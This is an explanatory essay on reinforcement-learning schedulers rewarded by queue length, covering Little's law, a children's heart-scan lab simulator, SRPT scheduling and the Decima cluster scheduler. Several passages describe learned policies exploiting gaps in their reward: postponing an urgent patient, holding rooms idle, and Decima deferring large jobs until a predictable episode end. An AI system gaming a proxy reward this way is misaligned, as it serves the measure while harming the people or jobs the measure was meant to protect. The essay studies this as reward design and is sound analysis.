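# When a scheduling reward counts only queue length: how reinforcement learning can miss waiting times and urgency

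## What a count of the queue measures and what it leaves out

Scheduling is the repeated choice of who or what a scarce resource serves next. A hospital with one ultrasound machine makes this choice every time an examination ends. A traffic light controller makes it every few seconds, when it either holds the green light or gives it to the other road, and the operating system on a busy server makes it many times a second. Most of these systems follow rules that people wrote, such as "first come, first served" or "urgent cases before routine ones".

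Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward. At each step the program receives the state, which is the information designers give it about the system, such as how many patients are waiting and whether the machine is free. It picks an action and gets back a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the rule, learned or hand-written, that links states to actions. Training aims to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Designers commonly multiply each later reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. Later rewards then count for less, and the sum stays finite even if the system never stops running.

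What people want from a scheduler is hard to express as one number per minute, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the goal. For queues, an obvious choice is minus the number waiting. Under this count reward, a minute with two people in the queue scores minus two and a minute with an empty queue scores zero. Researchers have trained schedulers on it for settings as different as road junctions and a children's heart-scan laboratory. It is easy to measure, and it has a mathematical property that makes it look much closer to the real goal than most proxies do.

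### The counts add up to the waiting

Draw a grid with a row for each person and a column for each minute. Write a 1 wherever that person spends that minute waiting, and a 0 everywhere else. Each column then adds up to the number waiting in that minute, and each row adds up to one person's waiting time. Whether one adds the columns or the rows, the grand total is the number of 1s in the grid, so

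$$\sum_t n_t = \sum_i w_i$$

where $n_t$ is the number waiting in minute $t$ and $w_i$ is the waiting time of person $i$, in minutes. The argument makes no use of the order of service, the pattern of arrivals or the length of anyone's examination. With one count per minute and no discounting, a program that maximises the return from the count reward therefore minimises the total time that everyone together spends waiting. For a fixed number of people it minimises the average wait too.

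Earlier designers of RL traffic signals combined queue length, delay, waiting time and other measures in one reward, with hand-set weights. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) showed that queue length alone is enough if the aim is a low average travel time. In their derivation, average travel time equals the time it would take to drive through an empty junction plus a term proportional to the average queue. They then trained a controller on queue length and simulated it on traffic data from twelve real intersections. It had the lowest average travel time of the seven methods they compared at every intersection. The rival controllers differed in more than their rewards, so the reward alone doesn't explain the margin. The result is still decent evidence that the simple reward trains well as measured by average travel time, the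 only measure they report.

Queueing theorists know the same fact as Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of people in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each of them spends there. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, established it for long-run averages in systems whose statistical behaviour does not drift over time. Practitioners have only finite records, often from days with a rush hour in the middle, so Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gave a three-line proof for a period of length T that starts and ends with the system empty. If N people arrive in that period and A is the area under a graph of the number in the system against time, then L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, and multiplying the last two gives the first. The same area gives both L and W because, as Little puts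 it, someone who stands in line and can be counted is also accumulating minutes of waiting. The proof assumes nothing about who goes first. *The Transient Cost of Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023), which studies programs that must learn while the queue builds up, relies on this generality when it uses the finite-period law to turn results about average queue length into results about average time in the system, whatever the policy.

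Queue counts add up to the total waiting time only if they are taken once per unit of time. A designer can easily break this condition by accident, for example by giving the reward once per decision, when each examination begins. With three patients and no new arrivals, the numbers still waiting at those moments are two, one and zero. These add up to three whatever order the patients are seen in and however long the examinations last. To recover the total waiting time, the designer must multiply each count by the time until the next one.

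The count and the waiting time must also cover the same people over the same part of their stay. Little's W usually includes the service itself, while a waiting-room count leaves out the patient on the table. Either convention works if used consistently, but a mismatch can matter. In *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained schedulers that assign short cloud-computing tasks to processor cores. They define a task's latency as the time from its arrival to its first turn on a core, and total latency as the integral over time of the number of tasks that have not yet started. A task that starts, loses its core to another task and rejoins the queue is waiting again but is no longer counted. Very short turns therefore lower the count, which is why the low-latency scheduler has an 8-millisecond turn among its options.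 Zhao and colleagues count the time these interruptions add separately, as runtime, and train a second scheduler to keep it low.

Zheng and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their proof, but their controller's learning rule keeps a discount factor, as most RL programs do. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, a minute of waiting one hour from now counts about 0.55 times as much as a minute of waiting now, so the program minimises a total that gives less weight to later minutes. This weight depends only on when the waiting occurs, not on who is waiting. In any given minute, someone who has already waited three hours adds one to the count, the same as someone who has just sat down.

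### An urgent patient with a long examination

If three patients arrive together at a clinic with one machine and each needs a 30-minute examination, one goes straight in, one waits 30 minutes and one waits 60. Their waits total 90 minutes in any order. Even if one of the three is urgent, the return is the same whether that patient goes first or last, so training on the count doesn't favor either order.

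The problem is worse when examinations differ in length. Patient A is urgent and needs 60 minutes. Patients B and C are routine and need 20 minutes each. The table gives the waits in minutes. Swapping B and C doesn't change any of the totals.

| Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Total waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

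Each examination delays everyone behind it by its full length. Putting A first delays two people by 60 minutes each, whereas putting B first delays two people by 20 minutes each. A program that minimises the count will therefore learn to leave the urgent patient until last, which is the right choice under its reward. Compared with A, B, C, the order B, C, A shortens the waits of B and C by an hour each and lengthens A's by only 40 minutes. Discounting does not change the ranking, since the order B, C, A never has more people waiting than A, B, C. Adding the patient on the table to the count does not change it either, since this raises all three totals by the same 100 minutes.

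B, C, A would be the best order if every minute of everyone's time mattered equally, which is close enough to true for many queues, so this isn't a bug in the learning. The problem is that the arithmetic above leaves out urgency, meaning the harm that each further minute of waiting does to a particular person or job. Hospitals grade urgency as acuity.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once it becomes a target.

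Queue counts determine total waiting under every policy, because the relationship is arithmetic. Total waiting is a less dependable guide to good service. In a clinic whose staff always take urgent patients first, a shorter queue probably means better care, since the staff can shorten it only by working faster or adding capacity. Once a program can also change the order, it can shorten the queue by postponing A, so a shorter queue may no longer mean better care.

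### Spread, urgency and information

A count of the queue may leave out how much waiting times vary and how urgency differs among the people waiting, so a scheduler may lack the information needed to act on either.

A count of the queue hides how waiting time is spread across patients, even when all patients are equally urgent and all examinations take equally long. Suppose seven patients each need ten minutes. Two are there when the clinic opens, and one more arrives every ten minutes until minute 50. If the staff always take whoever has waited longest, one patient goes straight in and the other six wait ten minutes each. If they always take the newest arrival, six patients do not wait at all and one waits an hour. Under both policies, exactly one person is waiting throughout that hour. The two sequences of rewards are therefore identical, and no discount factor or amount of extra training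 can separate the policies. Telling them apart requires looking at the longest waits.

The tail can also grow without limit. Suppose routine patients who need 20 minutes arrive exactly 20 minutes apart, so that they alone fill the machine's time, and A arrives with the first of them. If the staff take each routine patient on arrival, the count stays at one, and A is always the one waiting. If they take A first, three routine patients are waiting an hour later, and the count stays at three. Minimising the count therefore means never examining A. Engineers call this starvation, which means that a system passes over a person, job or queue indefinitely while it serves others. A real clinic has gaps in its day, and A would be examined in one of them, but A's lengthening wait would not make that happen any sooner.

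A designer can partly account for urgency by counting urgent and routine patients separately and multiplying the urgent count by a fixed weight, because Little shows that the law holds separately for each class of customer. But a small weight may not change who goes first. If each minute A waits counts double, the order B, C, A has a penalty of 100 points and A, B, C has a penalty of 140, so the reward still favors examining A last. In this example, A goes first only when the weight exceeds 3, the ratio of A's examination time to B's. A fixed weight also does nothing about the spread of waits within a class, because A's hundredth minute of waiting adds the same penalty as the first.

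Waiting times can be missing from the state as well as the reward. The traffic controller that Zheng and colleagues trained receives only the number of vehicles in each lane and the current phase of the signal. They had good reason to keep the state this simple, because adding the average waiting time raised the average travel time from 31.66 to 39.35 seconds in simulated uniform traffic. But a controller with this state cannot distinguish a car that has just pulled up from one that has sat through three red lights. If a designer later added a penalty for long waits, it would penalize the controller for something it could not observe.

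Zhao and colleagues faced a related problem. Their single count of unstarted tasks does not show which cores have the long queues, and tasks can pile up behind one busy core while others stand idle. They added penalties for uneven queues to the reward, with smaller weights than the count itself. I would call these penalties mostly a training aid if Zhao and colleagues did not also list starvation among the things they want to discourage. Uneven queues raise later counts anyway, so the penalties mainly lower the reward sooner. They do not indicate which tasks are urgent.

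Telling the program how urgent each patient is does not help by itself either. If the designers of the clinic's scheduler add each patient's acuity to the state but leave the reward as a plain count, the program will use acuity only to the extent that it helps predict the length of the queue. Where urgent patients tend to need long examinations, as A does, acuity helps the program identify which patients to postpone to keep the queue short.

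## A children's heart-scan laboratory: training on the number waiting

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford has a laboratory for echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. Most of its patients come for a general scan, and some for a fetal scan during pregnancy. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of this laboratory and trained a scheduler in it, using a reward that is mostly a weighted count of waiting patients. They first released the study under another title and revised it heavily in October 2026. In the revision, they openly acknowledge what the reward leaves out and give enough detail to trace much of the scheduler's odd behaviour to particular terms in the reward.

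The data come from a log that staff kept by hand for one working week. It lists 184 patients, between 31 and 41 a day, with many blanks where somebody skipped a step or didn't write down a time. From this log, Sun and colleagues estimated how often patients don't show up, how early or late they arrive, and how long a scan takes.

Each simulated day has the same 38 appointments. Nine are fetal scans, one an hour from 8:15 a.m., and the other 29 are non-fetal. Only one of the laboratory's seven rooms is equipped for fetal scans, and only four of its six sonographers, the specialists who perform the scans, can do them. Every scan needs a free room and a free sonographer of the right kind. One patient in ten doesn't show up, some sonographers are on leave, and the rest take breaks at random. Scans last between 15 and 150 minutes and average about 51. The doors close at 5 p.m., but patients already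 inside still get their scans, and the simulation runs until 7 p.m.

The laboratory has a good deal of spare capacity. On an average day, about 34 patients arrive and need some 1,700 minutes of scanning, while the sonographers on duty have about 3,000 minutes in total before closing. The fetal room has less room to spare because fetal patients fill about three-quarters of its day. Most of the time, an arriving patient can go straight in, so there is no scheduling decision to make. Better scheduling can help only when the laboratory is crowded, or when a non-fetal patient could take the fetal room shortly before a fetal patient needs it.

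Sun and colleagues first compared hand-written rules, running each for 365 simulated days. Every rule that reserved rooms and sonographers for particular patients in advance produced longer average waits than serving patients as they came. The two best rules, called policy 1 and policy 2, do not look ahead. Policy 1 takes patients who came on time, in order of how long they have waited, and then late patients in the same way. Policy 2 does the same, then gives any leftover rooms to patients who came early.

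### Thirteen numbers, 729 actions and a list of charges

Each minute, the program receives a state made up of 13 numbers. Six are counts of waiting patients, one for each combination of fetal or non-fetal with early, on time or late. Four are counts of the free rooms and free sonographers of each kind, two are counts of the sonographers on break, and the last is the time of day. "On time" means within 10 minutes before or after the appointment. An early patient who is still waiting 10 minutes before the appointment moves into the on-time group.

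In each action, the program sends in zero, one or two patients from each of the six groups. That makes 3⁶ = 729 actions, though many are unavailable at any given moment because there aren't enough patients or rooms. The program is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained on 30,000 simulated days with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute.

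All the rewards are charges, so the best possible score is zero. The table gives the charges that apply throughout the day.

| Situation | Points charged per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Each on-time patient waiting | 4 |
| Each late patient waiting | 2 |
| Each early patient waiting | 0 |
| Each on-time or late patient waiting while a suitable room and sonographer are idle | 10 extra |

After 5 p.m., each patient still waiting adds a further penalty every minute, set at 10 points in the 2025 version. Patients still in the laboratory at 7 p.m. add another penalty. Anyone who arrives after the laboratory closes adds no penalty, because the simulator counts them as a no-show.

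The reward is therefore a count with fixed weights per class, plus some extras. The weights favour punctual patients, as policies 1 and 2 do, so the laboratory's staff would recognise the preference. They affect many patients. The curve Sun and colleagues fitted to arrival times implies that about half of all patients come more than 10 minutes late and only about 6% come more than 10 minutes early.

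The program chooses a group and how many patients to take from it. If three late non-fetal patients are waiting and the action is to take one, a separate rule has to pick which one. For the hand-written rules, Sun and colleagues specify the patient with the longest wait, but they do not say which rule applies to the learned policy. If the simulator uses the same order, then that order, not the learned policy or the reward, protects the patient who has waited longest. Every scan in the simulator draws its length from the same distribution, so taking the newest arrival in a group instead of the oldest would leave the expected penalty unchanged.

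The program also can't postpone patients with long examinations, because all scans share one duration distribution and it has no information about which will run long. In the log, fetal scans took 56 minutes on average and non-fetal scans 48, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, so Sun and colleagues merged the two. With separate distributions, the reward would have slightly favored putting fetal patients behind the others.

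### A tie with the best hand-written rule

The learned policy matched policy 2 on average waiting time. Sun and colleagues also ran policy 2 and checked at each step what the learned policy would have done in the same state. The two differed only in a few isolated time slots. Even with 729 possible actions, this much agreement is roughly what one would expect in a laboratory with so much slack.

After 5 p.m., the learned policy incurred a higher penalty than policy 2. The program's reward includes a special penalty for those hours, so this is a failure by the program's own measure.

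It is unclear what the tie shows. In the 2025 version, Sun and colleagues took the close results as strong evidence that policies 1 and 2 were practically optimal. In the revision, they leave open whether the tie comes from the problem or the algorithm. This is the better reading, because a program that has learned imperfectly can also tie with a simple rule. The 2025 version includes an example of imperfect learning. With unlimited rooms and staff, any policy that sends everyone in gets a perfect score of zero, but the trained program still left a few patients waiting on some days. In another test, with four rooms and three sonographers, it did clearly worse than both rules. The revised program did about as well as policy 2 when conditions changed, without retraining.

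All the reinforcement learning results in the revision come from one training run with one random seed. The 365 test days show how this network performs under different arrival patterns, but another training run might have produced a noticeably better or worse scheduler. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also made no statistical comparison between the policies and did not check the simulator against what happened in the real laboratory. The learned policy ran only in the simulator, so it harmed no patients.

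### Early arrivals, late arrivals and idle rooms

When a patient comes 30 minutes early, the program is not penalized for the first 20 minutes of the wait, even if a room and a sonographer are free the whole time. The learned policy tended to leave such patients waiting. In one example from the 2025 version, policy 2 sends in an early non-fetal patient at 11:04 a.m., while the learned policy does nothing.

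Taking early patients can still help indirectly, because a scan done now will not compete for a room later. Sun and colleagues note that this is generally the right choice at the start of the day, when a scan hardly delays anyone else, but the program did not learn it consistently. They blame the design of the penalties and too little training, and both explanations seem right. Because the penalty for early patients is zero, the program gains nothing at the moment it takes one. The possible benefit comes later and depends on who turns up, while the scan risks blocking a punctual patient within the hour, at a penalty of 4 points a minute. Fixing this would hardly change the average wait, because only about two patients a day come early. If each of them waited an extra quarter of an hour, the average over all patients would rise by less than a minute.

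The reward penalizes waiting by late patients, yet the learned policy held some of them back at busy hours while a suitable room was free. The class weights can make holding them back the choice with the lower penalty. Suppose one room and one sonographer are free, a late patient is waiting, an on-time patient will arrive in 5 minutes, and each scan takes 50 minutes. If the late patient goes in now, the on-time patient waits 45 minutes at 4 points a minute, for a penalty of 180. If the program holds the room, the late patient waits 5 minutes at 12 points a minute, because the idle penalty applies, and then 50 minutes at 2 points a minute, for a total of 160. Holding the room lowers the penalty by 20 points but adds 10 minutes to the total waiting time. Discounting narrows the difference, but holding the room still has the lower penalty.

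When the on-time patient is 10 minutes away, the idle penalty makes holding the room the worse choice. Without that penalty, holding would be the better choice for gaps of up to about 16 minutes. The program can't know that somebody is about to arrive, but it does know the time of day. Because the appointments are the same every day, it could learn that a fetal patient is usually due around a quarter past the hour. Sun and colleagues gave a similar explanation in the 2025 version, noting that taking a late patient may delay the next fetal arrival when there is only one fetal room. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the revised program had learned the timetable. The holding back may be partly good planning under the weights and partly error.

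Early in training, the program also left rooms idle while patients who could have used them waited. A plain count already discourages this, since a patient who goes in stops adding to the count from the next minute. But the difference is only 4 points a minute for an on-time patient, and the total penalty changes by more than that whenever a few people arrive together. A network that starts with arbitrary estimates for hundreds of actions can take a long time to learn such a small effect. The extra 10 points raise the penalty for leaving an on-time patient waiting beside a free room from 4 points a minute to 14. In the 2025 version, the penalty was only 1 point for each idle pair of room and sonographer, and it applied even when there was nobody to scan, so the program had no control over much of it.

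The reward does cover the hours after 5 p.m., so the poor results then need a different explanation, and Sun and colleagues point to discounting. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, a 10-point penalty at 5 p.m. counts as about 3 points at 3 p.m. and about a quarter of a point at 11 a.m. A program deciding at 11 a.m. whether to use a free room therefore gives almost no weight to the overtime that an idle half-hour might cause.

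That can't be the full explanation, though, because policy 2 gives no weight to the future and still did better after 5 p.m. It makes up for this by filling a room whenever it can, so the day's work gets done early. The learned policy looks far enough ahead to hold a room for a patient due in 5 minutes, but until the afternoon, the consequences of a scan that starts late in the day are mostly beyond its horizon.

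### Are the number waiting and the waiting time "not equivalent"?

Sun and colleagues concede that their design "relies solely on the number of waiting patients" and ignores how long each has waited. They also state that the number waiting and the waiting time are "not equivalent". Taken literally, and without discounting, this is wrong for the two main charges. The counts add up to the waiting within each class just as they do for a whole queue, so

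$$\sum_t \left(4\,n_t^{\text{on time}} + 2\,n_t^{\text{late}}\right) = 4\,W^{\text{on time}} + 2\,W^{\text{late}}$$

where $n_t$ is the number of patients in that class who are waiting in minute $t$, and $W$ is the total number of minutes that patients spend waiting in that class. If the reward as a whole differs from a weighted total of waiting time, the difference must come from elsewhere in the design.

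Discounting is one source. Seen from the start of a wait, with a charge of one unit per minute, the first hour costs

$$\sum_{k=0}^{59} 0.99^k = \frac{1 - 0.99^{60}}{0.01} \approx 45.3$$

units, and the second hour costs 0.99⁶⁰ times as much, or about 24.8. On a stopwatch both hours are 60 minutes. The sum never exceeds 100 units however long the wait goes on, so at the outset one patient who never gets a scan costs slightly less than two patients who wait 70 minutes each. The laboratory's closing time and its evening charges prevent anything so extreme, but the direction of the error is clear. A long wait looks cheaper in advance than it will turn out to be.

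The discount depends on when the waiting occurs, not on who is waiting, so it doesn't give less weight to patients who have already waited an hour. The second hour also carries a penalty of 45.3 units, counted from when that hour begins.

Early arrivals are another source of mismatch between the reward and waiting time. If waiting time is measured from arrival, it includes the minutes before these patients join the on-time group, but the reward does not penalize those minutes. A smaller mismatch runs in the other direction. For a patient who comes early, the hand-written rules start the clock at the appointment time, whereas the reward subtracts 4 points for each minute the patient waits, starting 10 minutes before the appointment. If a patient comes 8 minutes early and goes in exactly on schedule, the waiting time by that clock is zero, but the program loses 32 points.

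The reward also includes idle and evening charges, which are not part of a total of waiting minutes. The idle charge is larger than either waiting charge, so it can override them. In the example with the late patient, a gap of 10 minutes is enough for the idle charge to reverse the choice. After 5 p.m., a minute of waiting carries a larger charge than it does at noon. The hospital may well prefer this, since staff want to go home, but the program is no longer minimising waiting time alone.

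Sun and colleagues seem to be concerned mainly with the state. Like the state of Zheng and colleagues' traffic controller, it contains only counts and not individual waits. This doesn't affect whether the two sums agree, but it limits what the program could do if the goal were more than a low total, for example that no one should wait over an hour. For future work, Sun and colleagues suggest adding individual waiting times to the state and penalties for waiting time to the reward.

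### Why a count is easier to learn from

Sun and colleagues kept the number of patients waiting as the reward because they considered waiting time harder to learn from. They report no experiment that trains the same program on both measures, so this is a judgement rather than a finding, though there are decent arguments for it.

Subtracting one point for each minute a patient waits, as the minute passes, gives the same reward as counting the patients waiting. A different waiting-time reward needs different timing or a different scale. It could, for example, apply the penalty for the whole wait when the patient goes in. The program would then get no signal while the patient waits, and a large penalty when it does the right thing and calls them in. Discounting makes this worse. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, discounting back to the start reduces the penalty for a 100-minute wait to 36.6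 points and the penalty for a 200-minute wait to only 26.8. Beyond about 100 minutes, delaying the patient further makes the discounted penalty smaller. The count doesn't have this defect, because every extra minute adds to the penalty.

Another possibility is to subtract each patient's accumulated wait from the reward every minute, so that someone who has waited an hour lowers the next minute's reward by 60 points. This does discourage long waits, but the penalty can't be calculated from the 13 numbers in the program's state. Three late patients who have each waited 5 minutes produce the same state as three who have each waited an hour, even though the accumulated waits total 15 minutes in one case and 180 in the other. The network can't distinguish that difference from noise. Adding the waits to the state would solve this, but Sun and colleagues warn that extra variables would make training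 substantially more demanding. Their concern seems reasonable, since Zheng and colleagues' traffic controller did worse once they added average waiting time to its state, although it used a different network and managed queues of cars.

Random arrivals also add noise. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) illustrates this with a program that sends each arriving job to one of two servers, knowing only the length of each queue. Because job sizes also vary greatly, a good decision followed by a burst of large jobs can score far worse than a bad decision followed by a quiet spell, so the program has trouble telling good decisions from bad. Many training methods compare each return with a baseline, the return expected from that state, and reinforce actions that do better. In the example, the program came close to the best policy with a baseline calculated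 separately for each sequence of arrivals, but not with the usual baseline.

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) applies the same idea to a scheduler for computing jobs. Its designers replay one sequence of arrivals in several training runs and compare the results only with each other, so the differences come from the scheduler's own choices.

The heart-scan program got new arrivals on every training day, so it had to average out this noise over many days. The noise favors a count over waiting time only to a degree, since a burst of arrivals raises both. In the two-server example, the program had only queue lengths and still struggled. A count does react at once and settle as soon as the queue clears, whereas accumulated waits reflect a burst for as long as the people who arrived in it are still there. That would make it harder to connect a penalty with the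 decision that caused it. Sun and colleagues were probably right about this for their network, but they could have settled it by comparing the two measures on the same simulator.

### No grade of urgency in the log

Four columns of the log describe the patient's case. They record the subspecialty and whether the visit involves chemotherapy, a fetal scan or research, but not how urgently the patient needs the scan. Some hospital schedulers weight waiting by acuity, but this log had no acuity measure to include in the state or the reward. In the 2025 version, Sun and colleagues wrote that relying on the count limited the program's ability to make "urgency-sensitive decisions". The revision changed the phrase to "patient-level decisions", which fits the data better, because replacing the count with individual waiting times would have let the program identify who had waited longest but not who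 was most ill.

Bennett, Stout and colleagues (2022) set out such grades for adult heart scans in British guidance, *Clinical indications and triaging for adult transthoracic echocardiography*. An outpatient should have an appropriate but routine scan within six weeks and an urgent one within two. A patient already in hospital should have an urgent scan within 24 hours and an emergency scan within 60 minutes.

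For outpatients, the clinically important decision comes when someone books the appointment, because half an hour in a waiting room is trivial next to a limit of two weeks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased inference for echocardiogram urgency prediction using double machine learning*, studied 34,293 heart-scan appointments from 2019 at a large hospital in Minnesota, where staff often booked patients first come, first served, which they say lengthens the waits of urgent patients. They had no clinical grade either, and labelled an appointment urgent if it fell within two days of the booking. An urgent patient whom the staff had failed to fit in would count as non-urgent, so the label partly reproduces the booking practice it is meant to improve.

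This makes the lack of a grade easier to defend in a simulator that covers only booked outpatients and, as Sun and colleagues state, is not meant for emergency care. It would be much harder to defend if the queue included emergencies, because an emergency patient with a 60-minute limit would add one to one of the six counts, the same as any other patient. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that emergency and inpatient cases compete for the same rooms in practice.

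The log does contain information about a milder kind of urgency, which the program could have used. Many patients go on from the scan to a clinic appointment, and the staff recorded the appointment time and whether the patient was more than 10 minutes late. Sun and colleagues open their paper by noting that a delayed scan can disrupt every later appointment of the day. Waiting matters more for a patient due in the clinic in 10 minutes than for one with the afternoon free, but the simulation stops following each patient when the scan ends, and neither the state nor the reward includes the clinic times.

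## Computing clusters: short jobs first, long jobs last

The heart-scan program had no way to tell which scans would run long, so it couldn't postpone them. Schedulers in computing often have more information about how long jobs will take. A web server can check the size of a file before sending it, and a data centre that runs the same reports every night has records of how long they took. A computer can also pause many kinds of job and resume them later. For a single server with known job lengths and the ability to pause jobs, queueing theorists have known since the 1960s which policy earns the highest return from a count reward.

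### Why the shortest job goes first

The policy is shortest remaining processing time (SRPT). Whenever a job arrives or finishes, the server runs the job with the least work remaining, interrupting another if necessary. *A Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time Discipline* (Schrage, 1968) shows that SRPT minimises the number of jobs in the system at every moment, a much stronger result than minimising the average. *A New Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time* (Smith, 1978) proves the same result differently. Both proofs assume that interrupting a job adds no overhead.

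A simpler proof takes any schedule that breaks the rule and repairs it one swap at a time. The teaching notes *Basic Scheduling Algorithms for Single Machine Problems* use it to show that SRPT minimises total completion time, and the same swap works for the count:

1. Suppose that at some moment the server works on job K, which needs 5 more minutes, although job I is also present and needs only 2.
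2. Mark the 7 minutes, wherever they fall in the schedule, that the server spends on either job from then on. Leave everything else alone.
3. Give the first 2 marked minutes to I and the other 5 to K.
4. The last marked minute has not moved, so the later of the two departures happens when it did before. The earlier departure now comes after 2 marked minutes. Previously it came after at least 3, because the server began with K.
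5. No other job is affected. The number in the system is therefore never higher than before, and for a while it is lower by one.

Repeating the swap, starting from the earliest breach, turns any schedule for a finite set of jobs into SRPT without raising the count at any moment. SRPT therefore keeps the count as low as possible at every moment, so it is best with or without discounting. The clinic that left its urgent patient until last was following the version of this rule for jobs that can't be interrupted.

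The proof holds only for a single server. With several, clearing all the short jobs first can leave one long job running alone while the other servers sit idle. *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* (2018) showed that SRPT still comes close to the best possible average response time as the load approaches capacity. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) gave the first policy that provably outperforms SRPT. That policy sometimes runs large jobs before small ones to keep more servers busy. The purpose is to speed up the jobs that come later, not to favor the large ones.

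### Do the long jobs starve?

If short jobs keep arriving, SRPT keeps putting them ahead of a long one. Many engineers concluded that long jobs would starve, and they avoided the policy even though it minimizes average response time. Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001) tested this belief mathematically in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* by comparing SRPT with processor sharing, in which the server divides its capacity equally among all jobs present. Processor sharing is a common standard of fairness because it slows jobs of every size by the same expected factor.

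Their model has one server and random arrivals, and they focused on heavy-tailed job sizes, where a few enormous jobs account for much of the work. Under these conditions they found the unfairness to large jobs "surprisingly small". If the server is busy less than half the time, there is no unfairness by this standard, because a job of any size has an expected response time (from arrival to completion) at least as short under SRPT as under processor sharing. This holds for every distribution of job sizes, and Harchol-Balter (2013) calls it the All-Can-Win theorem in the textbook chapter *Scheduling*.

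At higher loads the answer depends on how much longer the long jobs are. Take a server that is busy 95% of the time, with short jobs of length $s$ making up 90% of the work and long jobs of length $\ell$ the rest. Under processor sharing, every job takes on average 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its own length. Under SRPT, the standard formulas give a long job an average response time of

$$T_\ell = \frac{V}{1-\rho_s} + s + \frac{\ell - s}{1-\rho_s}, \qquad V = \frac{\rho_s s + \rho_\ell \ell}{2(1-\rho)}$$

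where $\rho_s$ = 0.855 and $\rho_\ell$ = 0.095 are the shares of time the server spends on each kind of job, $\rho$ = 0.95 is their sum, and $V$ is the average amount of work a new arrival finds in the system. The first term is the wait before the long job gets its first turn. The other two cover the time from then on, when short jobs interrupt it until it has less than $s$ left to run.

If the short jobs are a hundredth as long as the long ones, a long job takes about 14 times its own length to finish. That is faster than under processor sharing, even though every short job goes ahead of it. If the short jobs are half as long, a long job takes about 40 times its own length, twice as long as under processor sharing. Heavy-tailed workloads resemble the first case. The engineers' fear is much better founded when job sizes are close together.

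Web traffic is heavy-tailed. In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues tried the policy on a real server. They modified Linux and the Apache web server so that connections with little left to send went first, approximating SRPT with six priority classes. In tests that replayed recorded traffic over a local network, the average response time at high loads fell by a factor of three to eight. They also counted open connections, and ordinary sharing left three times as many at one load and five times as many at another.

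At a load of 0.95, the highest tested, only 500 of a million requests finished later than under ordinary sharing. In a variant where each visitor made several requests in a row, the largest request took 9.5 seconds on average instead of 8.0, while the largest 1% as a group took 1.09 seconds instead of 1.12. Harchol-Balter and colleagues explain that a fairly large request competes only with smaller requests, which in heavy-tailed traffic may make up less than half of the total load. The largest request must wait for a gap, but once it starts running, its remaining size shrinks and its priority rises.

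Gaps appear as long as the load is not too close to 1, unlike in the clinic, where patient A waited indefinitely. These results counter the claim that SRPT generally sacrifices long jobs, but they are averages for jobs of a given size and don't show how long the worst waits are. They also assume that only a job's size matters, so a long job that somebody needs urgently gets the same treatment as one that could run overnight.

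### Decima: the count as a deliberate choice

RL researchers have used the count because they wanted a low average. The best-known example is Decima, a job scheduler that Hongzi Mao and colleagues presented in 2019 in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. It runs on Spark, which processes large data sets. Spark splits each job into stages, some of which depend on the results of others, and runs them on a pool of slots called executors. Decima repeatedly chooses which stage to run next and how many executors that stage's job may use.

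After the $k$-th action, at time $t_k$, the program receives the reward

$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\,J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous action. The elapsed time is there because decisions in a cluster come at irregular intervals. By Little's law, as Mao and colleagues note, this reward targets the average completion time.

They tested Decima on a real cluster with 25 worker machines and 50 executors, using queries from a standard database benchmark. In one test, 20 jobs arrived together, and 23% of the jobs contained 82% of the work. Across 100 such batches, Decima's average completion time was 21% lower than that of the best hand-written rule, which they tuned separately for each batch. In another test, 1,000 jobs arrived at random, 45 seconds apart on average, for a load of about 85%. Only one of the hand-written rules could keep up with the arrivals,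 and Decima's average completion time was 29% lower than that rule's.

When jobs arrived at random, most of Decima's gain came from finishing small jobs sooner, as the theory predicts. Decima gave small jobs extra executors only while these still sped them up. A rule that gave every executor to the smallest job wasted capacity and caused a growing backlog, because small jobs cannot use so many executors efficiently. In a simulation based on about 20,000 jobs from the Chinese company Alibaba, Decima finished jobs of every size sooner, on average, than the best competing rule. Long jobs can therefore also benefit when better scheduling wastes less of the cluster's capacity.

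The training procedure did cause starvation during development. RL programs usually train in episodes, which are separate simulated runs. When every episode ended at a predictable time, the program learned to put off certain large jobs until the end, because it received no penalty for jobs still unfinished when the simulation stopped. In a cluster where jobs never stop arriving, the same policy passed over some jobs indefinitely. Mao and colleagues fixed this by ending each episode at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. The expected time left is then the same however long the episode has lasted, so the program cannot learn to put jobs off until a predictable end.

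Training only on batches caused a similar failure. When all the jobs arrive at the start, leaving the large ones until last gives the lowest total, and they still run once the small ones are done. When jobs keep arriving, the large ones may never run. The batch-trained version starved large jobs as the load increased, and above a load of 65% its average completion time was worse than the tuned hand-written rule's. The count reward would have penalised this starvation if it had occurred in the training runs, because a job that never finishes keeps adding to the count.

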